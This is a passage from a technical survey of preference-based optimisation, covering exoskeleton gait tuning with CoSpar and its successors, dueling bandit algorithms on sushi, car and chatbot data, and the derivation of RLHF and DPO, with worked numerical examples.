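Tucker and colleagues' first algorithm, CoSpar, uses Thompson sampling. It draws one utility function from the surrogate and selects the gait with the highest utility under that function. The wearer tries that gait and compares it with the previous one.

González and colleagues adapted Thompson sampling to their surrogate over pairs. They draw one possible set of winning chances from the surrogate and pick the option with the highest average chance as the first in the duel. Its opponent is the option against which its chance of winning is most uncertain. This differs from choosing the duel with the least predictable result. If two options have each won 50 of 100 duels against each other, the next result is still a coin flip, but the odds are already known to within about five percentage points.

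They tested this rule on four functions with one or two dimensions, using 200 duels and 20 repetitions. It consistently did better than random duels, pure exploration and an older rule based on expected improvement.

Two newer rules consider how good the final choice will be. The expected utility of the best option, known as EUBO, is the average of the higher of the two utilities:

EUBO(A, B) = E[max(u(A), u(B))]

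This favours pairs that probably contain a very good option, but it assumes that the person will always identify the better one. The knowledge gradient allows for mistakes:

KG(A, B) = P(A wins) × (highest estimate if A wins) + P(B wins) × (highest estimate if B wins)

Strictly, the current highest estimate should be subtracted, but it is the same for every duel. Earlier work approximated the estimates that would follow each answer. Wu and Gardner's update formula computes them exactly, but from a surrogate that is still approximate.

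The difference matters most when the two options are similar. Suppose two gaits share the highest estimate, and no other gait would overtake them after either answer. The gain from comparing them depends on how uncertain the difference between their utilities is:

| Standard deviation of the difference | Gain according to EUBO | Gain according to the knowledge gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.40 | 0.28 |
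| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.09 |
| 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.004 |

In the last row, the wearer's errors are much larger than any likely difference between the gaits, so the answer is almost useless, but EUBO still includes the full gain.

Wu and Gardner compared the rules on six functions with two to seven dimensions. Each search began with four duels per dimension and continued for 100 more. They set the noise so that answers about the best 1% of options were wrong 10% of the time, and later 30%. At the lower noise level, the knowledge gradient beat random duels, EUBO and a standard rule for numerical scores on five of the six functions. It still performed well at the higher noise level. The standard rule was also competitive, although Wu and Gardner hadn't adapted it to comparisons.

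When the answers contained no errors, the knowledge gradient did worse than EUBO on a two-dimensional version of the Levy function, which has many local peaks. After 50 queries, its choice fell short of the maximum by 0.0191, compared with 0.0182 for EUBO. The knowledge gradient still modelled the answers as noisy, so it avoided comparing similar options and spread its queries around the estimated peak. EUBO chose pairs close to the peak, which worked well because every answer was reliable. The gap is only about 5%, but it shows that the knowledge gradient can be too cautious if it overestimates the noise.

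### The exoskeleton trials

Tucker and colleagues first tested CoSpar on three able-bodied people, with 15 step lengths between 8 and 18 centimetres. Each person walked in 20 gaits and compared each one with the gait before it. They could also suggest a change, such as a slightly longer step. The algorithm treated a suggestion as a comparison that the suggested gait had won, even if nobody had tried that gait. In simulations, these suggestions always improved the search.

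After five trials, CoSpar had narrowed the range of promising step lengths. After 20, the participants tried the three gaits that the surrogate rated highest, average and lowest, without knowing which was which. All three participants' rankings matched the surrogate's. One participant also completed two searches over pairs of settings, first step length and duration, then step length and width. The blind rankings again matched the surrogate's.

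CoSpar updates its estimate for every gait on a grid, which made it inconveniently slow with four settings and unworkable with five or more. With ten values for each of six settings, the grid has a million gaits, and the table of correlations between them has a trillion entries.

Tucker, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Human Preference-Based Learning for High-dimensional Optimization of Exoskeleton Walking Gaits*, solved this problem with a version called LineCoSpar. Before each trial, it draws a random line through the best gait so far and considers only points on that line and the gaits already in its data. With ten points per line, it never considers more than 68 gaits in a 30-trial search.

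Six able-bodied people used LineCoSpar to tune step length, duration, width and height, as well as pelvis roll and pitch. After 30 trials, they compared the gait LineCoSpar had found with four random gaits, without knowing that the search had ended.

| Search | Participants | Settings | Trials per search | Validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoSpar | 3 | 1 | 20 | All three blind rankings matched the surrogate |
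| CoSpar | 1 of the same 3 | 2 | 20 | Both blind rankings matched the surrogate |
| LineCoSpar | 6 | 6 | 30 | The found gait won 20 of 24 comparisons with random gaits |

Four of the six people preferred the found gait every time, one preferred it three times out of four, and one preferred it only once. Four comparisons are too few to tell whether the search failed for that last person or the person answered inconsistently. Beating random gaits is also a fairly easy test, because a gait can pass it without being close to the best.

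The results support tuning the gait for each person. The chosen step lengths ran from 8.4 to 17.7 centimetres, almost the full range available, and the tallest participant had the shortest step. None of the participants had paralysis, and Tucker and colleagues expect people with paralysis to have different preferences.

In *Personalized Lower-limb Exoskeleton Assistance via Preference-based Bayesian Optimization*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) tuned a lighter device that adds force at the hips while the wearer walks. They adjusted six settings of its force pattern, using an algorithm that draws more of its candidates from regions where the estimated utility is high. The algorithm needed 20 iterations, each comparing two patterns, and reached a validation accuracy of 90.7%. An earlier preference-based method needed 50 iterations to tune four settings, as well as training data from other people.

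Energy use is more informative for this device because its wearers do their own walking. Tuned assistance reduced energy use by 14.5% to 15.4% compared with walking unassisted. That reduction combines the benefit of assistance with the benefit of tuning it.

### Mapping the whole landscape

CoSpar is designed to find the best gait, so in a simulation with two settings, the utility function it learned had a sharp peak around the best option but was inaccurate elsewhere. In *ROIAL*, Li, Tucker and colleagues (2020) instead aimed to learn an accurate utility function over all the gaits that a wearer finds acceptable. Designers can use such a function to see which settings matter and where wearers disagree.

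Their algorithm chooses gaits by information gain about the utility function, as the robot studies did. Exploring every kind of gait would mean repeatedly giving people ones that feel unsafe, so the wearer also rates each gait in a category such as "bad", "neutral" or "good". The algorithm avoids gaits that it expects to fall into the lowest category. It considers a gait only if

estimated utility + λ × standard deviation > threshold

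where the threshold is the boundary of the lowest category and λ sets how cautious the algorithm is. Suppose the threshold is 0 and a gait has an estimate of −0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.5. With λ = 0.5, the left side is 0.05 and the gait remains a candidate. With λ = −0.45, it is −0.425 and the algorithm excludes the gait. In simulations, the cautious setting led to fewer bad gaits, and predictions about the acceptable ones were about as accurate as without any restriction.

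A rating with five categories carries up to 2.3 bits of information, more than twice as much as a comparison. Ratings are probably less reliable, because the wearer has to remember every earlier gait to use the categories consistently. Comparisons also distinguish between gaits in the same category, so the algorithm uses both.

Li and colleagues tested ROIAL with three non-disabled people and four settings: step length, step duration, pelvis roll and pelvis pitch. They found similarities and differences between the participants' preferences, and identified the settings that most influenced the participants' answers. However, ROIAL gives less detailed information near the best gait, so LineCoSpar would be better for someone who only wants a comfortable gait.

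The LineCoSpar trials did allow a rougher comparison between wearers. Tucker and colleagues tested two opposing measures of stability against the answers from the validation stage. One, which scores a gait higher for keeping the body's weight over its support, predicted all of one participant's preferences but only half of another's. The other, which scores more dynamic walking higher, predicted all of the second participant's preferences and an eighth of the first's, so no single formula for a comfortable gait would have suited both.

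### More settings than a line can search

LineCoSpar works best when a few combinations of settings account for most of a person's preferences. *Local Preferential Bayesian Optimization* (Menn, Kober and colleagues, 2026) presents methods that don't depend on this. They search close to a promising option instead of exploring the whole space. A region half as wide in every direction contains 1/64 of the space when there are six settings, and about one four-billionth when there are 32.

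One method, TuRPBO, searches inside a box around the best option so far. The box grows after several successes in a row and shrinks after several failures. Another, PrefSQP, compares the current option with random neighbours, uses the surrogate to estimate the slope and curvature there, and searches in the direction of the estimated peak.

The researchers tested these methods on random functions with 8 to 96 dimensions, allowing ten evaluations per dimension. Local search did best when there were many dimensions and utility changed over short distances. On very smooth functions, it sometimes became stuck near a poor starting point and did worse than global search. TuRPBO was the most robust of the local methods because its search box starts out large.

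They also tuned the controllers of two simulated legged robots with 33 and 102 parameters, and TuRPBO gave the best final performance. Each search used five random trials per parameter to find a reasonable starting point, then ten more per parameter. The robot with 102 parameters took 1,530 trials, far more than any exoskeleton wearer could complete. At the same rate, tuning just six exoskeleton settings would take 60 trials after the random ones, twice as many as in the LineCoSpar study. Local search is therefore more promising for improving a gait that already works than for finding one from scratch.

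### Trials that fail outright

Some trials end before anyone can judge them, for example because a drone hits the ground or a wearer refuses to continue. A standard preferential method treats such a trial as an ordinary loss, which shows only that it was worse than the trial it was compared with. If that other trial was also poor, the method may soon select settings similar to those that failed.

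In *Preferential Bayesian Optimization with Crash Feedback*, Menn, Stenger and Trimpe (2026) let users report a crash, meaning any outcome they consider completely unacceptable. Their method, CrashPBO, adds virtual comparisons in which each crashed option loses to every successful one, whether the success came before or after the crash. Ten successes and three crashes therefore add 30 virtual comparisons to the real ones. These lower the surrogate's estimates for settings similar to the crashed ones, so the acquisition rule avoids those settings.

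The researchers simulated functions on which about half of all settings crashed. They compared ordinary EUBO with CrashPBO for three ways of choosing the opponent in each duel:

| Opponent of the new option | Crash rate with EUBO | Crash rate with CrashPBO |
|---|---|---|
| Best option so far | 30% | 11% |
| Previous option | 34% | 17% |
| Another new option | 18% | 12% |

The largest reduction was 63%, from 30% to 11%. CrashPBO also found slightly better settings, and its results were best when each new option was compared with the best so far. CoSpar and LineCoSpar instead compare each gait with the previous one, because the wearer has just walked in it. To compare a new gait with the best so far, the wearer would have to walk in the best one again, whereas an operator watching a robot can look at a plot of an earlier run.

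Menn and colleagues then tested the method on real machines. Three people each tuned a small drone's backflip in 15 trials and ended up with different flips, one small, one round and one fast. Each person had two or three crashes, and a crashed trial typically took 75 seconds instead of 25. In 20 attempts to swing a pendulum upright, CrashPBO failed four times, EUBO eight times and random search nine times.

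Benavoli and colleagues include failures in the likelihood, which treats a trial as more likely to succeed if its utility is high. One surrogate can therefore learn from both failures and comparisons. On a test problem where some settings produced no result, this method found the best valid setting faster than adding a large penalty for invalid ones.

Neither approach guarantees safety, since both learn about failures only when they occur. They may also steer the search away from a good setting that lies close to a failure, because the surrogate models similar settings as having similar utilities. Atalante avoids the most serious failures because its library contains only gaits that engineers designed to be stable.

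### When the kernel misjudges smoothness

The kernel's length scale determines how far each answer spreads. The earlier example, in which a wearer prefers a 13-centimetre step to a 10-centimetre one, gives very different results for different length scales:

| Length scale | Estimate for 10 cm | Estimate for 13 cm | Estimate for 16 cm (untested) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 cm | −0.46 | 0.46 | 0.01 |
| 3 cm | −0.23 | 0.23 | 0.28 |
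| 10 cm | −0.03 | 0.03 | 0.09 |

If the length scale is too short, the surrogate can predict almost nothing about untested gaits, so the search needs a trial in every part of the range. A length scale that is too long makes the surrogate extrapolate the trend, which may direct the search past a narrow peak.

A system can estimate the length scale from the answers, but this makes the search less reliable. When Menn, Kober and colleagues had each method learn the kernel settings instead of giving it the correct ones, the performance of a batch version of EUBO and of one local method changed noticeably. The exoskeleton studies mostly avoided this problem by fixing the settings in advance. Li and colleagues note that estimating them during the trials can take a lot of computation. However, a fixed length scale may not suit a wearer whose comfort changes more sharply than usual with step length.

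Methods designed to avoid failures are especially sensitive to this choice. SafeOpt, which tries only settings that its surrogate predicts to be safe, crashed rarely in Menn and colleagues' simulations when its kernel was correct. On standard test functions, where the researchers had to choose the kernel settings by rule of thumb, it crashed slightly more often than CrashPBO and sometimes failed to leave the small region where it started.

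Some benchmark results make the problem look easier than it is. Siivola and colleagues set their kernels by fitting a Gaussian process to 2,500 error-free values of the function they were about to optimise, whereas a LineCoSpar participant provided at most 29 comparisons and 30 suggestions.

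## Duels with and without a utility model on sushi, cars and chatbot answers

A catalogue of 1,000 options contains 499,500 pairs. RUCB and double Thompson sampling, dueling bandit algorithms for comparing rankers, treat each pair as a separate unknown. If utility is a weighted sum of 20 features, an algorithm has only 20 weights to learn, and every duel helps to estimate them. This advantage depends on the weighted sum being roughly right.

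In *Preference is More Than Comparisons*, Wang, Sun and Li (2025) tested both approaches and a compromise of their own on the same problems. Their method keeps a preference matrix but estimates the preference for each pair partly from duels between similar options.

### How regret grows with options and with features

Algorithms that use features can handle options that change from round to round, such as the products that suit each new visitor to a shop, a setting called contextual dueling bandits. In *Optimal Algorithms for Stochastic Contextual Preference Bandits*, Saha (2021) studied the case where utilities are weighted sums of *d* features. An ordinary bandit algorithm that tried to maximise wins would fail here because it would settle on pairing the best option with the worst, when it should pair the best option with itself.

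The table compares how regret grows with the number of options (K), features (d) and rounds (T). Bounds with √T leave out logarithmic factors.

| Method | Assumption | Growth of regret |
|---|---|---|
| RUCB | A Condorcet winner | K² log T, later K log T |
| Saha's MaxInP | Utility is a weighted sum of features | *d*√T |
| Saha's staged elimination | The same | √(*d*T), the best possible |
| Kernel methods | Utility is smooth | γ√T |
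| Neural dueling bandits | A very wide network can fit the utility | *d̃*√T |
| GINOP | Utility belongs to a known class of functions | √(*D* log *N* × T) |

Ben Yahmed and colleagues list the kernel and neural bounds beside the one for GINOP, their own algorithm. Kernel methods make the same kind of smoothness assumption as Gaussian processes, and γ measures how much one can learn about such a function from T answers. The effective dimension *d̃* is a similar measure for a neural network. GINOP works with any class of utility functions chosen in advance, and *D* and *N* measure how complex that class is.

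The feature-based bounds barely depend on the number of options, but they grow as √T, which is much faster than log T. This is partly because the logarithmic bounds treat the margins between options as fixed, while the √T bounds hold however close the options are.

A method can also use features without a utility function. *Efficient and Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits under Realizability* (Saha and Krishnamurthy, 2021) gives an algorithm that reaches the best possible rate for a known class of functions. The user has to choose the class, and the only assumption is that it contains the true preference matrix.

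Most of the utility-based bounds also contain the very large constant for the flatness of the Bradley-Terry curve. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Saturation-Insensitive Dueling Bandits with General Function Approximation* that a bad estimate can go unnoticed where the curve is flat. If the true difference in utility between two options is 10 and the current estimate is 5, the model predicts that the better option wins 99.3% of the time, while the true figure is 99.995%. Hundreds of duels between the two might not expose the error.

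Zhang and colleagues analyse the rounds with very inaccurate estimates separately. The number of these rounds can be enormous, but it grows only logarithmically with T, so the constant no longer multiplies the main term of the bound. Ben Yahmed and colleagues reach a similar result and conclude that duels provide information as efficiently as direct scores. In both bounds, the constant remains in a smaller term that becomes negligible over a very long run but still matters over 200 duels.

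### Sharing evidence through feature weights

A utility-based algorithm needs to know how uncertain it is about the difference between any two options. For options with feature lists *x* and *y*, Saha's upper bound on the difference in utility is

*θ̂* · (*x* − *y*) + *η* √((*x* − *y*)ᵀ V⁻¹ (*x* − *y*))

Here *θ̂* is the vector of estimated feature weights, and *η* sets how cautious the algorithm is. The matrix V records the directions in which earlier pairs differed.

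Suppose 100 duels compared cars that differ only by one unit of engine size, and 4 duels compared cars that differ only in fuel type. With *η* = 1, the uncertainty is 1/√100 = 0.1 for one unit of engine size and 1/√4 = 0.5 for fuel type. For two cars that differ in both, it is √(0.01 + 0.25) = 0.51. These figures apply to any two cars in the catalogue with these differences, including cars that have never been in a duel.

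MaxInP begins with some random duels. It then keeps every option whose advantage over each rival has an upper bound above zero, and compares the two remaining options whose difference is most uncertain. Saha's staged algorithm has the better guarantee, but MaxInP often did better in Saha's experiments.

Wang and colleagues object that such bounds are heuristic and are not guaranteed to contain the true win probability. Saha proves that the estimated weights stay close to the true ones with high probability, but the proof requires the utility to be a weighted sum. If buyers like larger engines only up to 3.5 litres, the uncertainty still shrinks to 0.1 after 100 duels, even though the estimated weight fits no buyer, and nothing prompts the algorithm to keep checking.

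### A neural network as the utility function

The obvious remedy is a more flexible utility function. Verma, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Dueling Bandits*, replaced the weighted sum with a neural network, trained so that the Bradley-Terry model fits the answers so far. Each round has three steps:

1. Pick the option with the highest predicted utility.
2. For every other option, add a bonus to its predicted utility that grows with the uncertainty about how it compares with the first.
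3. Duel the first option against the one with the highest total.

A second version uses Thompson sampling to choose the opponent. The uncertainty formula is nearly the same as Saha's, but it replaces each option's features with a list of how much the network's output for that option would change if each weight changed slightly. Two options with similar lists are hard to tell apart, so a duel between them gets a small bonus.

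Verma and colleagues tested the algorithms on two invented utility functions, with five options and five features. One is ten times the square of a weighted sum of the features, so options at opposite extremes are equally good, which no weighted sum can represent. The other is a cosine, which rises and falls repeatedly. The network had two hidden layers of 50 units, or 2,800 weights, and the researchers retrained it every 20 rounds. Over 20 runs, both neural versions had lower regret than three linear algorithms, whose regret grew in proportion to the number of rounds. The researchers had tuned the amount of exploration for two of the linear algorithms and used the same setting for their own.

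The guarantee doesn't quite cover these tests. It assumes utilities between −1 and 1, which keeps the flatness constant to at most 9.5, but the squared utility function averages about 5.6 for features and weights drawn as in the experiment. The guarantee also requires a very wide network and an effective dimension that grows more slowly than √T.

A neural network removes the restriction on the shape of the utility function, but it still gives each option one number, so it cannot fit preferences that form a cycle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A.

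### Borrowing evidence from similar pairs

Wang and colleagues start from the preference matrix instead and add a way to share evidence. Before the duels begin, their method links options with similar features. After a duel in which A beats B, it continues as follows:

1. Find related pairs C and D, where C is similar to A and D is similar to B. If A and B belong to the same group, skip this step and borrow nothing.
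2. Ask a person or a language model how strongly the result bears on the choice between C and D, on a scale from 0 to 1.
3. Store this score as a weight, and keep only pairs with high weights.
4. Recalculate the estimates, and let RUCB or double Thompson sampling choose the next duel.

Suppose A and B have met *n* times, and there are *m* related duels whose weights add up to W. At round *t*, the new formulas are

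estimate = (direct wins + related wins) / (*n* + W)

margin of error = √(α (*n* + *m*) ln *t*) / (*n* + W)

With no related duels, these are RUCB's usual formulas. For example, take ten direct duels at round 100 with α = 0.51, and add ten related duels that all have the same weight:

| Evidence about A and B | Margin of error |
|---|---|
| Ten direct duels only | ±0.48 |
| Plus ten related duels, weight 1 | ±0.34 |
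| Plus ten related duels, weight 0.8 | ±0.38 |
| Plus ten related duels, weight 0.5 | ±0.46 |
| Plus ten related duels, weight 0.3 | ±0.53 |

At a weight of 0.3, the borrowed evidence makes the algorithm less certain than it was before. Wang and colleagues derive the threshold for one additional related duel. It narrows the interval if

weight > (*n* + W) × (√(1 + 1/(*n* + *m*)) − 1)

The threshold is 0.41 after one direct duel and 0.49 after ten, and it never reaches 0.5. If the pair already has borrowed evidence, the threshold is roughly half the average weight so far, counting each direct duel as 1. Weak evidence therefore lowers the threshold for adding more of it.

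The threshold concerns only the width of the interval. A related duel with a weight of 0.9 always narrows the interval, even if the weight is wrong and the two pairs are in fact unrelated.

### What the weakest weight costs

For the RUCB version, Wang and colleagues prove that regret grows in proportion to

K̂² log T / (weakest weight)

where K̂ is the number of groups of similar options or the size of the largest group, whichever is greater. If 100 options form ten groups of ten, K̂ is 10 and K̂² is 100, compared with 10,000 for 100 unrelated options. A weakest weight of 0.5 doubles the bound. A weakest weight of 0.01 multiplies it by 100, which cancels the whole benefit of grouping.

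The true dependence on the weakest weight may be worse. The proof adds up limits on the number of duels for each pair, and each limit has the square of the weakest weight in its denominator. If the final bound should also have the square, a weakest weight of 0.1 is enough to cancel the benefit. Because one poor link can spoil the guarantee, Wang and colleagues advise borrowing selectively.

The bound also assumes that whenever pair A uses pair B's duels, pair B also uses pair A's. Like RUCB's original guarantee, it requires α to be above 0.5, but the experiments used α = 0.1.

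### Five sets of simulated duels

Wang and colleagues compared their two versions with five existing algorithms, which did not include the neural ones. RUCB and double Thompson sampling use no features, while MaxInP, CoLSTIM and VACDB fit a weighted sum of features. CoLSTIM picks the option that looks best and then a strong rival. VACDB works in phases, and its regret bound shrinks when the answers are predictable.

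All the duels were simulated:

- **Sushi.** A dataset of 5,000 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi supplied the preference matrix. Each entry is the share of people who ranked one kind above another. Fatty tuna is the Condorcet winner.
- **Cars.** Sixty Americans on Amazon Mechanical Turk ranked ten cars described by body type, transmission, engine size and fuel. The Condorcet winner is an automatic hybrid SUV with a 3.5-litre engine.
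- **Multi-objective problems.** DTLZ2 and DTLZ7 are standard mathematical tests in which several goals conflict. The researchers took 100 compromise solutions to each, chose one at random as the favourite, and gave the others lower utilities the further they lay from it.
- **Chatbot answers.** GPT-3.5-turbo, an older OpenAI model, wrote 20 responses to each of five prompts. A small reward model stood in for the human judge.

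The regret bounds in this table give a rough idea of what to expect. They omit all constants and treat the five chatbot prompts as separate problems, as the existing algorithms had to.

| Test | Options | Features | Duels | K log T | *d*√T | Existing algorithms that did best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi | 10 | 7 | 2,000 | 76 | 313 | Those without features |
| Cars | 10 | 4 | 2,000 | 76 | 179 | Those without features |
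| DTLZ7 | 100 | 13 | 200 | 530 | 184 | Those with features |
| Chatbot answers | 5 × 20 | 768 | 2,000 | 599 | 77,000 | Double Thompson sampling |

In every row, the method with the smaller number won. Ten kinds of sushi make only 45 pairs, so 2,000 duels are enough to compare each pair 44 times, and there is little need to share evidence between pairs. On DTLZ7, 200 duels can cover at most 4% of the 4,950 pairs. For the chatbot, 768 numerical features represented the text of each response, so a weighted sum had far more unknowns than there were options.

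Wang and colleagues' algorithms improved on both RUCB and double Thompson sampling for sushi, cars and chatbot answers. VACDB did poorly on the rankings, and its regret kept rising steadily. On DTLZ7, the RUCB version of the new method did better than the Thompson sampling version, but for chatbot answers only the two Thompson sampling algorithms were efficient. For the chatbot, the new method could also use evidence from one prompt for another.

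The paper plots regret as curves averaged over ten runs and has no table of final values, but it gives numbers for how widely each algorithm spread its questions on the multi-objective problems. These numbers cover 2,000 duels per algorithm, which matches ten runs of 200.

| Algorithm | Different pairs compared, DTLZ2 | Different pairs compared, DTLZ7 | Evenness of the spread, DTLZ7 |
|---|---|---|---|
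| RUCB | 1,651 | 1,650 | 99.1% |
| Double Thompson sampling | 1,658 | 1,668 | 99.2% |
| MaxInP | 83 | 89 | 88.2% |
| CoLSTIM | 351 | 171 | 80.2% |
| VACDB | 687 | 484 | 46.0% |
| Borrowed evidence with RUCB | 1,020 | 875 | 94.8% |
| Borrowed evidence with Thompson sampling | 1,496 | 1,568 | 98.9% |

Evenness is the entropy of an algorithm's duels across pairs, as a percentage of its maximum, so 100% means that the algorithm compared all its chosen pairs equally often. RUCB and double Thompson sampling compared a new pair in almost every duel and had hardly begun to narrow down the options when the duels ended. VACDB had the opposite problem, with an entropy on DTLZ7 of 4.1 bits, equivalent to dividing all 2,000 duels equally among 17 pairs.

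An algorithm that has found the best option should stop testing the others, so variety is not a goal in itself. Wang and colleagues claim a better balance between regret and variety on these problems, which is weaker than claiming the lowest regret.

### What the tests can settle

Three algorithms based on weighted sums did badly on real people's preferences for sushi and cars. Wang and colleagues blame misspecification, made worse by features that mix categories with numbers. Their explanation is plausible, but a neural network might have handled the same features.

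The settings may also have affected the results. The three feature-based algorithms ran with the default settings of their published code. The matrix-based algorithms ran with α = 0.1, which the researchers compared with 0.51 and 0.8 on the same sushi and car data. RUCB and the new method's RUCB version were sensitive to this choice, while the Thompson sampling versions were not.

The other three tests can't show the value of doing without a utility function, because the researchers used one in each case to generate the answers through the Bradley-Terry formula. In DTLZ2 and DTLZ7, the utility function has a peak at the favourite solution, which a weighted sum cannot represent but a Gaussian process or a neural network could. These tests therefore show a weakness of weighted sums, not of utility functions in general.

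Even the sushi matrix combines the preferences of many people. If 60% of them rank tuna above shrimp, the simulated judge prefers tuna in 60% of duels, so disagreement between people is treated as inconsistency in one judge. An algorithm that does well on this matrix has found the most popular sushi, which may not suit a particular customer.

### Whether the method is still model-free

Wang and colleagues call their method model-free. It is utility-free, and with enough direct duels it could represent any preference matrix.

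Before then, its estimates depend on a different kind of assumption, because someone has to choose the features, the similarity measure and the cutoff, which was 0.85 in all the tests. For sushi and cars, similarity came from the Gower distance, which averages the differences across features of mixed types. Two sushi that taste alike but differ in price and popularity might miss the cutoff, and the algorithm would treat them as unrelated.

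GPT-3.5-turbo supplied the weights. In the paper's sample prompt, the model receives the information that a user strongly prefers ebi to anago and has to judge how this affects the choice between ebi and ikura. It outputs 0.8. The prompt wrongly describes ebi (shrimp) as a blue-skinned fish and ikura (salmon roe) as squid or octopus. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their framework has no explicit safeguard against biased annotations.

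It is also unclear what the score means. A model might output 0.5 as the probability that someone prefers C to D because it has no information about that preference. The formula would still treat the score as evidence and narrow the interval. Keeping only high scores reduces this problem.

The guarantee also assumes that if A beats B with probability *p*, then C beats D in a related duel with probability *p* times the weight. If *p* is 0.6 and the weight is 0.8, C should beat D 48% of the time. But B beats A 40% of the time, so by the same rule D should beat C 0.8 × 0.4 = 32% of the time. These figures add up to only 80%, although either C or D has to win. The assumption can hold in both directions only if the weight is 1.

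This affects the estimates because the formula counts each related win in full but only part of each related duel. If ten related duels, each with a weight of 0.8, all go the same way, the estimated win probability is 10/8, or 1.25.

The method therefore replaces one global assumption, the utility function, with many local ones, the weights. A wrong utility function can distort every comparison in the catalogue, whereas a wrong weight affects only the pairs whose estimates rely on it. But later answers can contradict a utility function's predictions, while nobody tests GPT-3.5-turbo's weights against people's answers before the algorithm uses them.

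### Whether direct duels correct the borrowed ones

Wang and colleagues answer that bad weights do limited and temporary harm. A related duel never counts for more than a direct one, and its effect fades as direct duels accumulate. After one direct duel, a single related duel can narrow the interval by up to 29% or widen it by up to 41%. After 100 direct duels, a related duel can narrow or widen it by only about 0.5%. They add that the method refines or discards its weights as it runs.

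The calculation is correct for one related duel, but related duels accumulate too. Suppose A beats B only 40% of the time but has won 35 of 50 related duels, each with weight 1. The combined estimate that A beats B will stay above one half until they have met about 100 times. If the weights are 0.8, it takes about 150 meetings, because the formula still counts all 35 wins but treats them as coming from only 40 duels.

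An algorithm will compare a pair that many times only if it keeps choosing it, and misleading evidence can stop it from choosing the right pairs. With ten kinds of sushi and 2,000 duels, it has enough duels to recover. On DTLZ7, where borrowing is most useful, the RUCB version of the method compared each of the 875 pairs an average of 2.3 times over all ten runs.

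## Training a language model with and without a reward model

Wang and colleagues' chatbot test used 20 fixed answers to each prompt, but a language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) can produce about 10⁴⁷⁰ different responses of 100 tokens. No method can estimate each one separately, so developers instead use comparisons to adjust the weights of the network that generates the responses.

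Each comparison consists of a prompt, two responses and a person's choice between them. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a reward model on these comparisons and then uses it to train the policy, while direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy on the comparisons directly.

### The two-stage pipeline

RLHF starts from a reference policy, a language model that has already learned to answer prompts by imitating examples. It then takes three steps:

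1. Draw pairs of responses, usually from the reference policy, and ask people which response in each pair is better.
2. Fit a reward model to the answers with the Bradley-Terry model. The reward model is usually a copy of the language model with a new last layer that outputs one number.
3. Generate new responses, score them with the reward model, and adjust the policy so that high-scoring responses become more likely. The standard algorithm for this is proximal policy optimisation (PPO).

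The third step maximises a regularised objective:

average of r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))

Here x is a prompt, y is a response drawn from the policy π, and π_ref is the reference policy. The average of the logarithm is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as they become less alike. The penalty makes the policy less likely to produce odd text that the reward model scores too highly, and β sets the strength of the penalty.

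A reward model can score any number of new responses without more human feedback. But PPO takes a lot of compute. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) calls the pipeline brittle because it has to coordinate four models: the policy, the reference model, the reward model and a critic that predicts future reward.

### Deriving DPO's loss

Rafailov and colleagues introduced the alternative in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). Lambert, in *Lecture 6*, of a course on training language models, derives it from the regularised objective, essentially as follows:

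1. Divide the objective by −β, which turns it into something to minimise. Since r/β is the logarithm of e^(r/β), the two terms combine into the average of log(π(y|x) / (π_ref(y|x) e^(r(x,y)/β))).
2. The denominator is the reference policy reweighted by reward. Its values don't add up to 1, so divide them by their sum, Z(x). The objective is now the KL divergence between the policy and this rescaled distribution, minus log Z(x), which doesn't depend on the policy.
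3. A KL divergence is smallest, at zero, when the two distributions are the same. The best policy is therefore π\*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) e^(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x).
4. Take logarithms and solve for the reward: r(x, y) = β log(π\*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x).
5. Put this reward into the Bradley-Terry model, which uses only the difference between two rewards. Both responses answer the same prompt, so β log Z(x) cancels.
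6. Replace π\* with the policy being trained, and choose its weights to make people's actual answers as probable as possible.

The result is DPO's loss for one comparison:

loss = −log σ(β log(π(chosen) / π_ref(chosen)) − β log(π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected)))

where σ is the logistic function. The cancellation in step 5 makes the method practical, because computing Z(x) would mean adding up all 10⁴⁷⁰ responses.

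Suppose that a prompt has only three possible responses, A, B and C, with rewards of 2, 1 and 0, and that the reference policy gives each a probability of one third. The formula in step 3 gives these best policies:

| β | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 37% | 33% | 30% |
| 1 | 67% | 24% | 9% |
| 0.1 | over 99.99% | under 0.01% | almost 0% |

With β = 1, the log-ratios to the reference are 0.69 for A, −0.31 for B and −1.31 for C. Each is lower than the true reward by log Z, a constant of 1.31, so the gaps between adjacent responses are still exactly 1. Anyone with the trained policy and the reference can therefore calculate the rewards up to that constant.

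### Reward-model-free but not utility-free

In the derivation, DPO's utility function is β log(π/π_ref), which step 5 connects to the Bradley-Terry model. DPO therefore can't represent cyclic preferences any better than a reward model can.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) can overfit when one response wins every comparison with another, a problem it inherits from the Bradley-Terry model. The loss keeps falling as the gap between the two responses' implicit rewards grows, so no finite gap minimises it. Identity preference optimisation (IPO), one of many variants that Lambert describes, changes the loss to limit this overfitting.

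Another weakness is that the loss depends only on the gap. At the start of training, the policy equals the reference and the loss is log 2, or 0.69. Suppose that β = 1 and that training lowers the chosen response's probability from 10% to 8% and the rejected one's from 10% to 2%. The loss falls to 0.22, although the policy has become less likely to give the response that people preferred. The ten percentage points that the two responses lost go to other responses, which people may never have seen. Lambert notes that the probability of chosen responses can fall this way in real training runs, and that some developers add a term to the loss to keep that probability up.

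### When the models are too weak

RLHF and DPO would end with the same policy if the formulas above held exactly, but they don't, because a real network can't represent every reward function or every policy. Shi, Song and colleagues (2026) worked out what happens in that case in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*.

The reward class is the set of reward functions the reward model can represent, and the policy class is the set of policies the language model can represent. The reward class is adequate if it contains the true reward function, and the policy class is adequate if it contains the truly best policy. To isolate the effect of weak classes, Shi and colleagues assumed unlimited comparisons, perfect optimisation and people whose choices follow the Bradley-Terry model. They judged each policy by the regularised objective, computed with the true reward.

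| | Reward class adequate | Reward class too weak |
|---|---|---|
| **Policy class adequate** | RLHF and DPO both find the best policy | DPO finds the best policy; RLHF can do worse |
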